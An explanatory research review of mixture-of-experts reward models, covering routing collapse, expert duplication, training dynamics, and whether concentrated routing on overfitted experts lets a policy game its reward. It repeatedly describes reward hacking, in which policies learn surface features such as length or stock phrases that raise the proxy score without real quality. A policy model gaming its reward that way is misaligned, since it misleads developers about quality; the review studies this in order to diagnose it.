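# Expert collapse and overfitting in mixture-of-experts reward models, and how they can amplify reward bias

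## What is a mixture-of-experts reward model, and what counts as collapse?

A mixture-of-experts reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers using several parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small network called the router sets how much each expert counts for a given input. Like any reward model, a mixture-of-experts reward model learns from human comparisons of answers, and its scores then guide the training of the language model, which is called the policy. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

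The argument for using several experts is that what makes an answer good depends on the question. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of safety, which should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer but hardly matters for a maths problem. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adds a theoretical argument. If the people who label the data belong to groups with different preferences, a single scoring function keeps an error that no amount of model capacity can remove, and the paper's lower bound on that error rises with the disagreement between the groups. It is less clear whether the added complexity helps in practice, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) still lists the choice between mixtures and a single conventional model as an open question.

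If the router comes to rely on one or two experts, the score depends on what those experts have learned, including their mistakes. Fu and Xue (2025) suggest in *UMM-RM* that policies come to game their rewards in this way. Researchers use "collapse" for several different conditions, one of which is often desirable, so we need to define these conditions before assessing that suggestion.

### Comparisons, scores and the policy

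A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers, with a label for the preferred one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one is the margin. Most reward models turn the margin into a probability with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(preferred answer wins) = σ(margin) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

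Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, which is −log σ(margin) averaged over all pairs. At a margin of 0, the model gives each response a 50% probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.13 at a margin of +2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2.

This loss depends only on the margin, not on the reason for a choice. On a pair where the longer answer is also more accurate, a model that responds to length can therefore do just as well as one that responds to accuracy. The loss also never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing margins up on pairs that the model already orders correctly. Wang, Xiong and colleagues point out that the labels are coarse, since a pair with ratings of 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair with ratings of 2 and 3.

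Once the reward model is ready, the policy writes answers and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it towards those that score well. Fu and Xue use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common choice. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that the policy started as, so the quantity that training maximizes is, on average over the policy's answers,

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

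Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the probability that the policy gives the answer, π_ref the probability under the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of every answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.5, for example, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 7.4 times as likely as an otherwise equal one. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, but this factor is the same whether the extra point came from a correct proof or from a stock closing phrase.

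The proxy reward is the score that the policy trains on. To check whether quality also improves, researchers score the same answers with a stronger reference model that isn't used in training, and this second score is the gold reward. Reward hacking shows up when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stagnates or falls. Verbosity is the usual example. Wang, Xiong and colleagues imagine a reward model whose high score for an answer comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length, so a policy trained on it is rewarded for padding its answers. Because the gold reward is also a model's output, comparing the two scores won't reveal a fault that both models share.

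### Two places to put the experts

In its simplest form a mixture computes the score as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁(x) · r₁(x, y) + w₂(x) · r₂(x, y) + … + w_K(x) · r_K(x, y)

There are K experts, r_k is the score from expert k, and w_k is its routing weight, a number between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1. The margin splits in the same way, so each expert adds its routing weight times its own margin. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) calls this product the contribution contrast and stresses that routing weights alone show which prompts an expert receives, not how it ranks answers. An expert with a low weight can add more to the final margin than one with a high weight. In an invented example, an expert with a weight of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1 adds 0.09, while an expert with a weight of 0.1 and a margin of 3 adds 0.30.

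The formula describes the prompt-gated design, in which the experts are scoring heads on top of a shared language model and the router's only input is the prompt. One example is ArmoRM, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, which has 19 heads. Each predicts the ratings that people or other models gave for a named quality, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. The researchers trained these heads first, froze them, and then trained only the router with the Bradley-Terry loss. In MiCRo, Shen and colleagues train the heads and router together on preference pairs without assigning a quality to each head, so any specialisation has to emerge during training. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) keeps that architecture, with linear heads on a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model, and varies the training objective. Both methods apply the logistic function σ to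 each head's margin separately and average the resulting probabilities using the router's weights, so every head gets its own correction from every pair. When scoring responses, the later model goes back to the plain weighted sum.

The other arrangement, the token-routed design, puts the experts deeper inside the network. Each layer of a transformer language model contains a feed-forward block that processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A token-routed model replaces such a block with several parallel versions, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Fu and Xue build their model by copying the feed-forward layers of a fine-tuned language model. One copy becomes a shared expert, active for every input, and the router chooses among the others. After training, they merge all the experts back into one ordinary network. MoRE, the model in *Exploring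 Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism* (2024), also has feed-forward experts inside a single small reward model. Its router selects the top few, and a final regression layer turns their weighted sum into the reward.

Each expert in a token-routed model transforms an internal representation rather than producing its own score. The model computes a score only at the end, after combining the outputs of all the active experts. More importantly for reward hacking, the router processes the answer's tokens as well as the prompt's, so two answers to the same prompt can take different routes, and a policy can change the route by changing its wording. In a prompt-gated model, the weights are fixed before the policy writes anything, so the policy can exploit the experts that the prompt has activated but can't activate others.

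Some published systems fit neither description neatly. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) proposes two levels; by Fu and Xue's account, a sparse router selects dense experts and a small network combines their outputs. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) routes between complete, separate reward models. Its router takes the prompt and both answers as input because, Wu and Lu argue, a reward model's reliability depends on the answers as well as the question. *PrefMoE* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning on recorded behaviour instead of text. Its router takes the most recent stretch of the agent's actions and surroundings as input, so the agent can shift the weights on the experts by acting differently, as a policy can with a token-routed model.

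### Three conditions under one name

Load collapse means that a few experts receive nearly all the routing weight across all inputs. Local concentration means that one or a few experts receive nearly all the weight for one kind of input, even if overall use is balanced. Expert duplication means that all the experts are in use but have learned nearly the same scoring rule. The table gives invented routing weights, listed in expert order, for a prompt-gated model with four experts and a data set in which half the prompts are legal questions.

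| | Load collapse | Local concentration | Expert duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths prompts (25%) | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Cooking prompts (25%) | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Legal prompts (50%) | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Average over all prompts | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
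| The experts' margins on one maths pair | 1.2, −0.4, 0.3, 0.8 | 1.2, −0.4, 0.3, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.2, 1.1 |

Load collapse is visible in the average weights, but local concentration is not, because the middle and right-hand columns have the same averages. Duplication cannot be detected from the weights at all. Finding it requires comparing the experts' own margins over many pairs, since two different rules can easily agree on a single pair.

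Wang, Mu and colleagues produced something close to each of these conditions by changing the training objective of a five-expert model on the Stanford Human Preferences data set, which consists of Reddit answers. They measured routing with normalized entropy, which is 0 when one expert receives all the weight and 1 when all receive equal weight. With the conventional objective, the average entropy per prompt was 0.996, almost perfectly uniform, and the experts' margins had an average correlation of 0.594, so the experts were partly duplicated. A term that favoured sparse routing, with nothing to counteract it, drove the entropy to 0.000 both per prompt and for the average weights, so one expert handled everything. When they added terms for balanced use and for diversity among the experts, the entropy was 0.200 per prompt and 0.986 overall, which matches the middle column of the table. Without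 the diversity term, the entropies were 0.087 and 0.984 and the correlation was 0.782, so routing was concentrated on each prompt and balanced overall, but the experts were duplicated.

In single runs, the model that had collapsed onto one expert ordered 70.24% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 69.62% for the balanced and specialized model. Someone who checked only accuracy would miss the collapse and might prefer the collapsed model.

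Local concentration is hard to judge because useful specialization looks the same. The specialized model gave one expert a weight of 0.967 for a question about electrons in an atomic shell, and another 0.989 for a dispute between a condo owner and the neighbours. A question about crushing garlic ten minutes before cooking went mostly to a cooking expert (0.877), and nearly all the remaining weight went to the expert that had handled the electron question, which seems sensible for a question about kitchen chemistry. Averaged over three runs, the experts beat their peers by 5.56 percentage points on their assigned categories, which would not be possible if the router never concentrated its weights.

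Concentration is therefore a fault only if the weight goes to the wrong expert. In the same experiments, the router gave 68% of the weight on cooking prompts to the most accurate expert for those prompts, and the mixture came within 0.39 points of a model with a single scoring head. Routing was less concentrated on academic prompts, but the mixture trailed the single head by 7.06 points. The largest share there, 36%, went to an expert with an accuracy of 65.80%, while the best expert, at 69.53%, received 24%. These results come from one run on one data set, and they measure accuracy on existing answers, not resistance to a policy optimized for high scores. They do show that a high routing weight alone is not evidence of harm.

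The literature uses "collapse" just as ambiguously. *PrefMoE* includes a balancing term "to prevent expert collapse", which penalizes average weights that depart from an equal share. This penalty would be exactly zero for the middle column above, so "collapse" in that paper can only mean load collapse. Shen and colleagues add a term that pushes the weights for each prompt towards uniformity, so that no single head dominates, while Wang, Mu and colleagues add one that pushes them away from uniformity. Unstable routing inside a policy that is itself a mixture of experts has a similar name, but it is a problem in the network that writes the answers, not the one that scores them.

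### Fu and Xue's claim

Lingling Fu and Yongfu Xue (November 2025, revised February 2026) argue that the router of a mixture reward model concentrates on a few experts for some inputs. Those experts may have overfitted, and may respond to length, templates or other surface features instead of quality. A policy trained on the resulting reward would then learn to produce those features. Fu and Xue propose merging the experts into a single network after training, which removes the router and so prevents the model from relying on one expert at a time.

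In the revised version, Fu and Xue write that reward hacking is "often triggered" in this way, but they offer this as motivation for the method and don't measure how often it happens. The paper reports no routing statistics, and its experiments compare the accuracy of finished reward models and the behaviour of policies trained on them. A better result after merging would be consistent with the proposed sequence, but also with other explanations, such as the ordinary benefit of averaging several noisy models.

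The claim comes apart into four links:

1. For some kind of input, the router gives nearly all the routing weight to one or a few experts.
2. The chosen expert has overfitted, so that it orders its training pairs much better than new ones.
3. What the expert has learned is a surface feature.
4. The policy finds answers that display the feature, and the proxy reward rises without a matching rise in the gold reward.

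"Often" is a strong claim here because all four links have to hold together. If, for illustration, each link held in 70% of the cases where the earlier ones did, the full sequence would occur in about 24% of cases.

Overfitting and reliance on surface features are easy to confuse, and each needs separate evidence. An expert can overfit by memorizing accidents of its training pairs that no policy could exploit. An expert can also learn to score longer answers higher without overfitting in the usual sense. If the people who labelled the data really did favour longer answers, this expert will predict their new labels well and pass a test on held-out pairs, but a policy could still exploit it.

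Reward models without a router also suffer from reward hacking, so a biased expert and a policy that exploits it are not enough to show that routing is at fault. Showing that collapse *amplifies* bias requires evidence that, on the inputs in question, the mixture rewards the surface feature more strongly than a single model trained on the same data does, or than the same experts do with equal weights.

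Fu and Xue use a token-routed model, but their claim is easiest to test on a prompt-gated one, where researchers can read each head's weight and check what that head rewards. A token-routed model may have a router in every converted layer, so the chosen expert can differ for each token and at each depth, and it has no score of its own to inspect. Measurements on prompt-gated models therefore bear on Fu and Xue's claim only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest where the policy can steer the routing through the answer it writes.

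## Why does a router settle on a few experts, and do reward-model routers do so?

Fu and Xue's claim starts with a router that gives nearly all its weight to one or two experts. Training can produce such a router unintentionally. An expert with a large routing weight gets larger corrections from each preference pair, so it improves faster, and its better predictions then raise its weight again. This loop follows from the loss functions of prompt-gated reward models, but the routing weights stayed almost equal in the reward models that Wang, Mu and colleagues trained without extra terms in the objective.

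### The loop in the training equations

MiCRo and the five-expert models from the previous section use the marginalized loss. For a single preference pair it is

L = −log P, where P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Here w_k is the routing weight of expert k, and p_k is the probability that this expert gives to the correct label, which is σ applied to its own margin. Shen and colleagues arrive at this loss by assuming that each label comes from one of K groups of people, with w_k as the probability that group k supplied it. Once the label is known, Bayes' rule revises that probability to

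h_k = w_k p_k / P

Statisticians call h_k the responsibility of expert k. It is larger than w_k if the expert predicted the label better than the whole mixture did, and smaller if the expert did worse.

The router computes one number per expert, the routing logit q_k, and the softmax function turns these logits into weights: w_k is e^(q_k) divided by the sum of the same expression over all experts. Gradient descent changes each quantity in the direction that lowers the loss. Differentiating L gives the size of these changes, up to the learning rate:

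change in q_k ∝ h_k − w_k

change in expert k's margin ∝ h_k (1 − p_k)

Suppose that two experts have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and give the correct label probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Then P is 0.77 and the responsibilities are 0.935 and 0.065. The router logits receive gradients of 0.035 and −0.035. The margins receive gradients of 0.187 and 0.032, so the favoured expert learns almost six times as fast. After one step with a step size of 1, the favoured expert's weight is 0.906, and the gap between the two probabilities has grown from 0.30 to 0.32. The favoured expert therefore starts the next step with a slightly larger advantage in both weight and probability.

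The conventional Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the weighted sum of the experts' scores, creates a similar loop. Each expert's correction is its routing weight times a factor that all experts share, so the corrections in the example are 0.201 and 0.022, exactly nine to one. The router raises the logits of experts whose margins exceed the mixture's margin, so a head that produces larger scores can gain weight even if it orders no more pairs correctly. ArmoRM trains its router with this loss after freezing its heads, so the router can still shift weight between heads, but a head can't improve when its weight rises.

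### What slows the loop

In the marginalized loss, the factor (1 − p_k) works against the loop, because an expert that already predicts a label with near certainty learns little more from it. With the weights still at 0.9 and 0.1, the favoured expert's gradient drops below the other's once the favoured expert's probability passes about 0.97. But the factor limits only the expert's learning. At a probability of 0.98, the favoured expert's responsibility still exceeds its routing weight by 0.046, so the router keeps shifting weight to it.

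The change in the logit can also be written as w_k (p_k − P) / P. If all the experts give the label the same probability, this change is zero for every expert, whatever their current weights. The loop therefore requires an initial difference in quality between experts that persists across many pairs.

A router's best weights also depend on whether the prompt shows which expert will be right. For example, two equally common kinds of pairs might have indistinguishable prompts, with the experts giving the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 on the first kind and 0.3 and 0.9 on the second. The router then does best by spreading the weight, because equal weights give an average loss of 0.51, while putting all the weight on either expert gives 0.65.

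Hard selection removes some of this protection. Many token-routed models run only the m experts with the highest logits for each token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a selected expert's logit changes according to whether a shift towards that expert's output would lower the loss, while an unselected expert's logit gets a gradient of exactly zero. The unselected expert also learns nothing from that token. It can return to the top m only if something else changes the ranking, such as a drop in a selected expert's logit, a change in the token's internal representation or a separate balancing term.

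Yoon and colleagues tested how good the selected routes are in trained language models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per token, they compared the router's choice in the last layer with 32 sampled alternatives of the same size. For tokens that the alternatives predicted poorly, the router's choice was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, and the best alternative raised the probability of the correct next token from 40.2% to 60.6%. Part of that gain is luck, because it comes from picking the best of 32 samples. The router's choice ranked in the top ten in 36.7% of cases, slightly more often than the 30% expected by chance, so its choices on these tokens were middling. Training had given the model no direct information about the better routes, because the loss covers only the experts that run. A prompt-gated reward model with soft weights does not have this problem, because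 every head scores every pair.

### How long concentration lasts

A router that has concentrated its weight may later spread it again, but theory suggests that this can be very slow. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analyse idealized training in continuous time, with a squared-error loss instead of a preference loss. They first hold the experts fixed. In one of their examples, three experts output the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target is (0.3, −0.5), below the line between the first two. From a suitable starting point, the routing weights approach 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Concentration is the correct solution here because any contribution from the third expert would pull the output away from the target.

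When the experts also learn, however, Xu and colleagues prove that every expert keeps some positive weight in the long run for a single shared target, no matter how slowly the experts learn relative to the router. If they learn very slowly, the router first follows nearly the same path as with fixed experts and can stay concentrated for a long time, so it may look collapsed if training stops during that period. The guarantee doesn't transfer to reward models because the proof relies on the prediction error shrinking exponentially, and the Bradley-Terry loss never reaches zero.

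Their analysis of recovery carries over more easily, because it doesn't depend on the form of the loss. With two experts, if w is the weight of a neglected expert that has become the better one, then

dw/dt = 2 w² (1 − w)² A

where A measures its advantage. The marginalized loss leads to the same equation if the logits for a prompt can move freely, with A equal to the difference between the experts' probabilities divided by P. Because of the w² term, a small weight barely responds to even a clear advantage. For illustration, with A fixed at 1, a neglected expert needs about 7 units of time to climb from a weight of 0.1 to 0.5, 54 units from 0.01, and 506 units from 0.001. With more than two experts, recovery can be much faster if the most heavily used of the other experts are also the worst ones, since the weight they lose has to go somewhere.

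Xu and colleagues also tried this in a small language model with six layers, eight experts per layer and two active experts per token. They pushed one expert's average routing probability down to between 0.5% and 4%, then counted the training steps it took to return to 5%. With ordinary training, recovery took an average of 796 steps, counting runs that hadn't recovered by the end as 1,024. When they removed the difference between the router gradients of the suppressed expert and a heavily used competitor on one class of text, recovery took 44 steps longer (95% confidence interval 31 to 58). This modest effect shows that how quickly a neglected expert recovers depends partly on how strongly particular inputs favour it over its competitors.

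The same paper describes a related result by Kiselev, who in 2026 published a two-expert model in which reinforcement competes with decay and an equal split can become unstable, a change called a symmetry-breaking bifurcation. In an invented example, the two logits are x and −x. x grows at a rate equal to the reinforcement strength times the current difference in load, and it decays at a rate of 1. If the reinforcement strength is below 1, any initial imbalance dies out. At 1.1 the split settles at about 75 to 25, and at 2 it settles at about 98 to 2. Two training set-ups that differ only slightly could therefore end in quite different routing patterns, and which expert receives more of the load would depend on a small initial difference.

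Such differences exist before training begins. In *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick study routers with random initial parameters. A random router spreads tokens across the experts if the tokens' internal representations are diverse. In deep networks these representations can become similar, and the router then sends most tokens to the same experts. Wang et al. argue that scaling down each layer's contribution in deeper networks reduces this initial imbalance. Their work concerns language-model architectures, but a token-routed reward model that starts from a language model has the same kind of representations.

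### Measuring the load

A common load metric is MaxVio, short for maximal violation:

MaxVio = (largest load − average load) / average load

An expert's load is the number of tokens it receives. If eight experts share 8,000 tokens and the busiest receives 3,000, MaxVio is (3,000 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 2. A value of 0 means perfect balance, and the maximum in this example, with one expert per token, is 7. For a prompt-gated model, average routing weights can replace token counts. The load-collapse column of the earlier table, where one of four experts had a weight of 0.97, then has a MaxVio of 2.88. The columns for local concentration and expert duplication both have a MaxVio of 0.

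Token counts can also hide load collapse when several experts handle each token. In a blog post on language models with about 50 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer, Li, Jin and colleagues recommend a second version of MaxVio that adds up routing weights instead of counting tokens. Suppose that each token goes to two of four experts, and that each expert handles half of all tokens. Whenever the router selects the first expert, that expert gets a weight of 0.9 and its partner gets 0.1. All other pairs split the weight equally. MaxVio is then 0 by token count but 0.8 by weight, because the first expert has 45% of the total weight instead of an equal share of 25%.

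Li and colleagues also describe experts that duplicate one another even when tokens are spread evenly among them. They observed this mostly in early layers, while later layers tended to rely too heavily on a few experts. One network can therefore show both duplication and load collapse at different depths.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 60 billion and 180 billion parameters, 768 experts per layer and eight active experts per token. Their case was even harder to detect. In the lower layers, the magnitude of the experts' parameters fell below a tenth of its initial value, but training loss, validation loss and load statistics all looked normal. When they switched off every routed expert in an affected layer, the model's quality barely changed, because the model was relying on a shared expert and the rest of the network instead.

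Jin and colleagues trace part of the shrinkage to the optimizer. AdamW, the usual choice, divides each update by the typical size of the gradient plus a small constant, epsilon. If gradients are around 10⁻¹⁰ and epsilon is 10⁻⁸, an update is only about 1% of its normal size, while weight decay keeps shrinking the parameters at the usual rate. Lowering epsilon restored the size of the parameters but didn't produce a matching improvement on downstream tasks. Adding a temporary extra loss to an early layer during the first 4,000 of 135,000 steps prevented the collapse in the 180-billion-parameter model and raised scores on two knowledge benchmarks by 2.8 and 4.8 points. The researchers conclude that experts acquire or miss their role early and that later recovery is difficult. These company-scale results come from a blog post, and the models were chosen to be unusually sparse so that the failure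 would be easy to see. They do establish that balanced token counts are a poor indicator of whether the experts contribute anything.

### What trained reward models do

Wang, Mu and colleagues provide the clearest routing measurements for reward models. They trained the five-expert models described earlier on 36,000 preference pairs from 16 Reddit communities, which they grouped into academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions. They did not give the models these category labels during training.

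The experiment compared three training objectives on the same architecture. The plain mixture used only the marginalized loss. MiCRo added its term for uniform routing. Sparse MoE added terms for sparse routing on each prompt, balanced use of the experts overall, and low correlation between the experts' margins. The table shows averages over three runs.

| | Plain mixture | MiCRo | Sparse MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
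| Accuracy on test pairs | 72.88% | 72.64% | 70.18% |
| Normalized routing entropy per prompt | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.157 |
| Average correlation between experts' margins | 0.594 | 0.525 | 0.010 |
| Categories matched to at least one expert | 67% | 42% | 100% |
| Expert purity | 60.80% | 50.27% | 84.76% |
| Expert specialization, in percentage points | −0.43 | 0.24 | 5.56 |

Purity is the share of an expert's 50 highest-weighted test prompts that belong to the expert's assigned category. Since 41% of the test pairs are academic, an expert given random prompts could reach about 41% purity, so MiCRo's 50% is not far above chance. Specialization is an expert's accuracy on its assigned category minus the average accuracy of all five experts on that category. By that measure, the plain mixture's experts were no better on their own categories than the other experts were. The mixture with specialized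 experts was 2.7 points less accurate than the plain mixture and about half a point less accurate than a single-head model, which scored 70.71%.

The equations above suggest why the plain mixture stayed so even. All five heads were linear functions of the same frozen features, which came from a model that could already judge answers, and they learned from the same pairs. They could easily have learned similar scoring rules, and the router gets almost no gradient when the experts are similar. The learning rates may also have helped, because the heads' rate was four times the router's, which gave the heads time to converge before the router's weights could move far. The researchers also applied dropout and random noise to the router to prevent collapse, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without any precaution.

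MiCRo's entropy of 1.000 is less surprising because its extra term, 0.5 times the sum of w_k log w_k, is lowest when all weights are equal. In the two-expert example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this term pushes the favoured logit down by 0.099, almost three times the upward push of 0.035 from the marginalized loss. If the experts didn't change, the weights would settle at about 0.7 and 0.3. The sparsity term has the opposite sign and, at the strength Wang, Mu and colleagues used, would push the favoured logit up by 0.143, four times the push from the marginalized loss alone.

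Their ablation covers 27 combinations of the three terms, with one run each. All 18 combinations with a sparsity term produced concentrated routing, and in eight of these a single expert took nearly all the weight across the data set. Without the sparsity term, seven of nine combinations gave almost uniform weights. The other two used only the diversity term. At the lower of its two strengths, the average entropy per prompt fell to 0.133 and the entropy of the overall weights fell to 0.139. This is load collapse, even though nothing in the objective directly rewarded concentration. Forcing the experts' margins apart probably made some experts worse than others, which set off the loop. Adding a balancing term to the diversity term brought the entropy back to 1.000.

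So the default failure in this design is that experts duplicate one another. The router concentrates on a few experts when the objective rewards it, or when another term makes the experts unequal and nothing keeps their use balanced. A prompt-gated model that has collapsed completely is equivalent to a conventional reward model, with one linear head on a frozen network.

Wang, Mu and colleagues found the same lack of specialization on larger and more varied data. With 20 experts trained on a sample from a collection of 700,000 preference pairs, specialization was 0.09 points for the plain mixture and 15.13 for the sparse version. The figures were 1.55 and 16.75 with a different 8-billion-parameter base model, and 0.73 and 7.88 with data from the LMArena comparison site. The sparse version still had some overlap, since three of its 20 experts mainly received requests for advice or suggestions,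 and the routing weights of one correlated strongly with those of the other two (0.95 and 0.93).

### Does the routing weight matter?

If the experts are near-duplicates, moving weight between them should rarely change which answer scores higher. Wang, Mu and colleagues tested this with a steering experiment. They trained ten-expert models on the Reasonable Preference Reversal data, in which the preferred answer depends on a stated criterion, such as clarity or creativity. They then removed the criterion from the prompt, picked the expert whose top prompts most often included it, and manually set that expert's weight to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

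In the sparse model, giving the expert full weight corrected more than 60% of the pairs that the model got wrong without it. Averaged over all weights, the sparse model corrected 4.20 percentage points more of these pairs than the next best model and introduced few new errors. The plain mixture responded much more weakly. Raising the weight of a randomly chosen expert also changed many verdicts in the sparse model, so part of the effect comes from having experts that disagree. This has mixed implications for Fu and Xue's claim, because specialized experts make the routing weight a useful control but also give a badly chosen expert more influence over the score.

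A second test froze the experts and retrained only the router on 50 examples for each of seven criteria. Accuracy rose by 25.81 points in the sparse model, 9.57 in the plain mixture and 9.35 in MiCRo. Again, reweighting the near-duplicate experts in the last two models achieved little. With the 8-billion-parameter base model, however, the plain mixture gained 21.49 points and MiCRo only 2.94, so how much the experts duplicate one another evidently depends on the base model as well as the objective.

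This retraining uses a method from Shen and colleagues that itself encourages the router to concentrate its weight. For each example, it computes target weights proportional to w_k times p_k raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is a temperature. At τ = 1 the targets equal the responsibilities h_k, but Shen and colleagues used 0.001 or 0.0001. At τ = 0.001, if two experts start with equal weights and give the correct label probabilities of 0.80 and 0.79, the first expert's target weight is about 290,000 times the second's. Each example therefore pulls the router towards a single expert, though its final weights may still be spread out because it has to fit many such targets at once.

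### How well does the router choose?

Wang, Mu and colleagues attribute the accuracy lost through specialization mainly to imperfect routing, because the best experts for academic and professional questions did not receive the largest weights. Their figures only partly support this. On professional questions, the most heavily weighted expert scored 67.45%, slightly below the best expert's 68.75%. On academic questions, the mixture scored 70.50% and its best expert 69.53%, so sending the whole category to that expert would have lowered accuracy. Choosing experts better for individual prompts might still have helped, but experts trained on narrower slices of the data may also be weaker.

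The size of the deficit in these categories is uncertain too. In addition to the academic and cooking deficits given earlier, the paper reports a deficit of 4.43 points for professional questions and a lead of 0.84 points for fiction. The four gaps to the single-head model, weighted by the number of test pairs, average about −4.0 points, but the same table gives an overall gap of −0.90. These figures can't both be right, so the category gaps are weak evidence that misrouting did much harm.

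Experts can avoid duplicating one another even without a diversity term. When Shen and colleagues trained ten MiCRo heads on the preference-reversal data, the heads differed widely. One ordered 100% of the clarity pairs correctly but only 33% of the creativity pairs, while another scored 9% and 86%. In these data, the same two answers appear with opposite labels under different criteria, so no single scoring rule can fit them all. On their second data set, of human ratings for helpfulness, verbosity and similar qualities, three of five heads had nearly the same profile and the other two resembled each other. How much the experts differ seems to depend on how much the labels conflict.

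### Token-routed reward models may behave differently

A token-routed design like Fu and Xue's may lack two features that helped keep expert use even in the prompt-gated models. The first is that every expert receives a gradient. Hard selection gives skipped experts none, so a small early difference can determine which experts learn at all. The second is the frozen base model used in the experiments above. Without it, training may change the internal representations that the router takes as input.

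If Fu and Xue's experts start as exact copies, they produce identical outputs at first, so the main loss does not favour routing to one over another. The router's initial parameters then determine which copies a token reaches. Only those copies start to change, and the loop can then amplify the difference between them and the rest. A shared expert can also learn whatever the routed experts fail to learn, as apparently happened in Jin and colleagues' models.

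Reward-model routers may also concentrate less than those in large language models. The most dramatic failures come from networks with 512 or 768 experts per layer, trained for tens of thousands of steps. Wang, Mu and colleagues trained their five-expert models for about 6,750 steps, and a reward model that starts from a finished language model may likewise train only briefly. The recovery equation implies that a short run gives a neglected expert little time to return, but a short run also gives the loop less time to build up a large imbalance.

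## Why would an expert overfit preference data more than a single model does?

Routing can leave an expert with a small share of an already small data set. Fu and Xue call this a central limitation of their kind of reward model, because each expert gets "too few effective training samples". They add a shared expert for this reason, but they don't measure how much any expert overfits. The argument is statistically sound, but it implies large errors only when the data is split very unevenly, and it leaves out what a mixture gains when preferences differ between prompts.

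### Fewer pairs per expert

Suppose a feature of an answer, such as containing a semicolon, has nothing to do with quality. Among pairs where only one answer has the feature, the preferred answer has it half the time. In a sample of n such pairs, the observed rate varies around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. The table shows the probability that the preferred answer has the feature in at least 55% of the sampled pairs by chance.

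| Pairs (n) | Standard error | Chance of at least 55% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | negligible |
| 1,250 | 1.4 points | 0.02% |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 4% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 16% |

For an expert trained on 300 pairs, about 4 of 100 worthless features would look useful, and another 4 would look equally harmful. Training would give weight to all eight, though none would help on new pairs. A single model trained on 10,000 pairs would give them no weight.

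The risk of overfitting is much lower when the data is split equally. If eight experts share 10,000 pairs equally, each gets 1,250, and only about 2 in 10,000 worthless features pass the 55% mark. For that share to reach 4%, an expert has to learn from just 300 pairs, or 3% of the data.

This argument requires local concentration, where an expert learns from a small region of the input space and then determines the scores there almost alone. Load collapse doesn't meet that requirement. An expert that receives nearly all the routing weight also receives nearly all the training data, so it should overfit about as much as a single model of the same size. The neglected experts may overfit badly, but they hardly affect the score.

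Soft routing weakens the effect, because every expert still learns a little from every pair. If an expert has a weight of 0.97 on 300 pairs and 0.01 on the other 9,700, and each pair counts in proportion to its weight, the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 530 pairs instead of 300. The chance of a spurious 55% agreement then drops from 4% to about 1%.

### A real pattern in one region

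An expert can also learn to rely on a surface feature without sampling noise. The next table uses invented data in which length predicts the label strongly for one kind of prompt and hardly at all for others. If length is the only feature, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the margin for the longer answer is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of labels that favour the longer answer.

| Kind of prompt | Pairs | Labels favouring the longer answer | Best margin for the longer answer |
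|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 1,000 | 80% | +1.39 |
| Factual questions | 5,000 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Maths | 4,000 | 48% | −0.08 |
| All prompts | 10,000 | 52.2% | +0.09 |

A model with one rule for all prompts gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.09. An expert that handles only advice gives a bonus of 1.39, almost 16 times as much. Longer answers really are preferred in the advice data, so testing on held-out advice prompts won't expose this bias.

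The same split helps on maths prompts, where a separate expert doesn't apply the length bonus learned from advice prompts. A single model can also learn the advice rule if its internal features combine length with prompt type, but routing makes the rule easier to learn, especially when the experts are linear heads. How much trained reward models favour length has to be measured separately.

### Sparse models on small data sets

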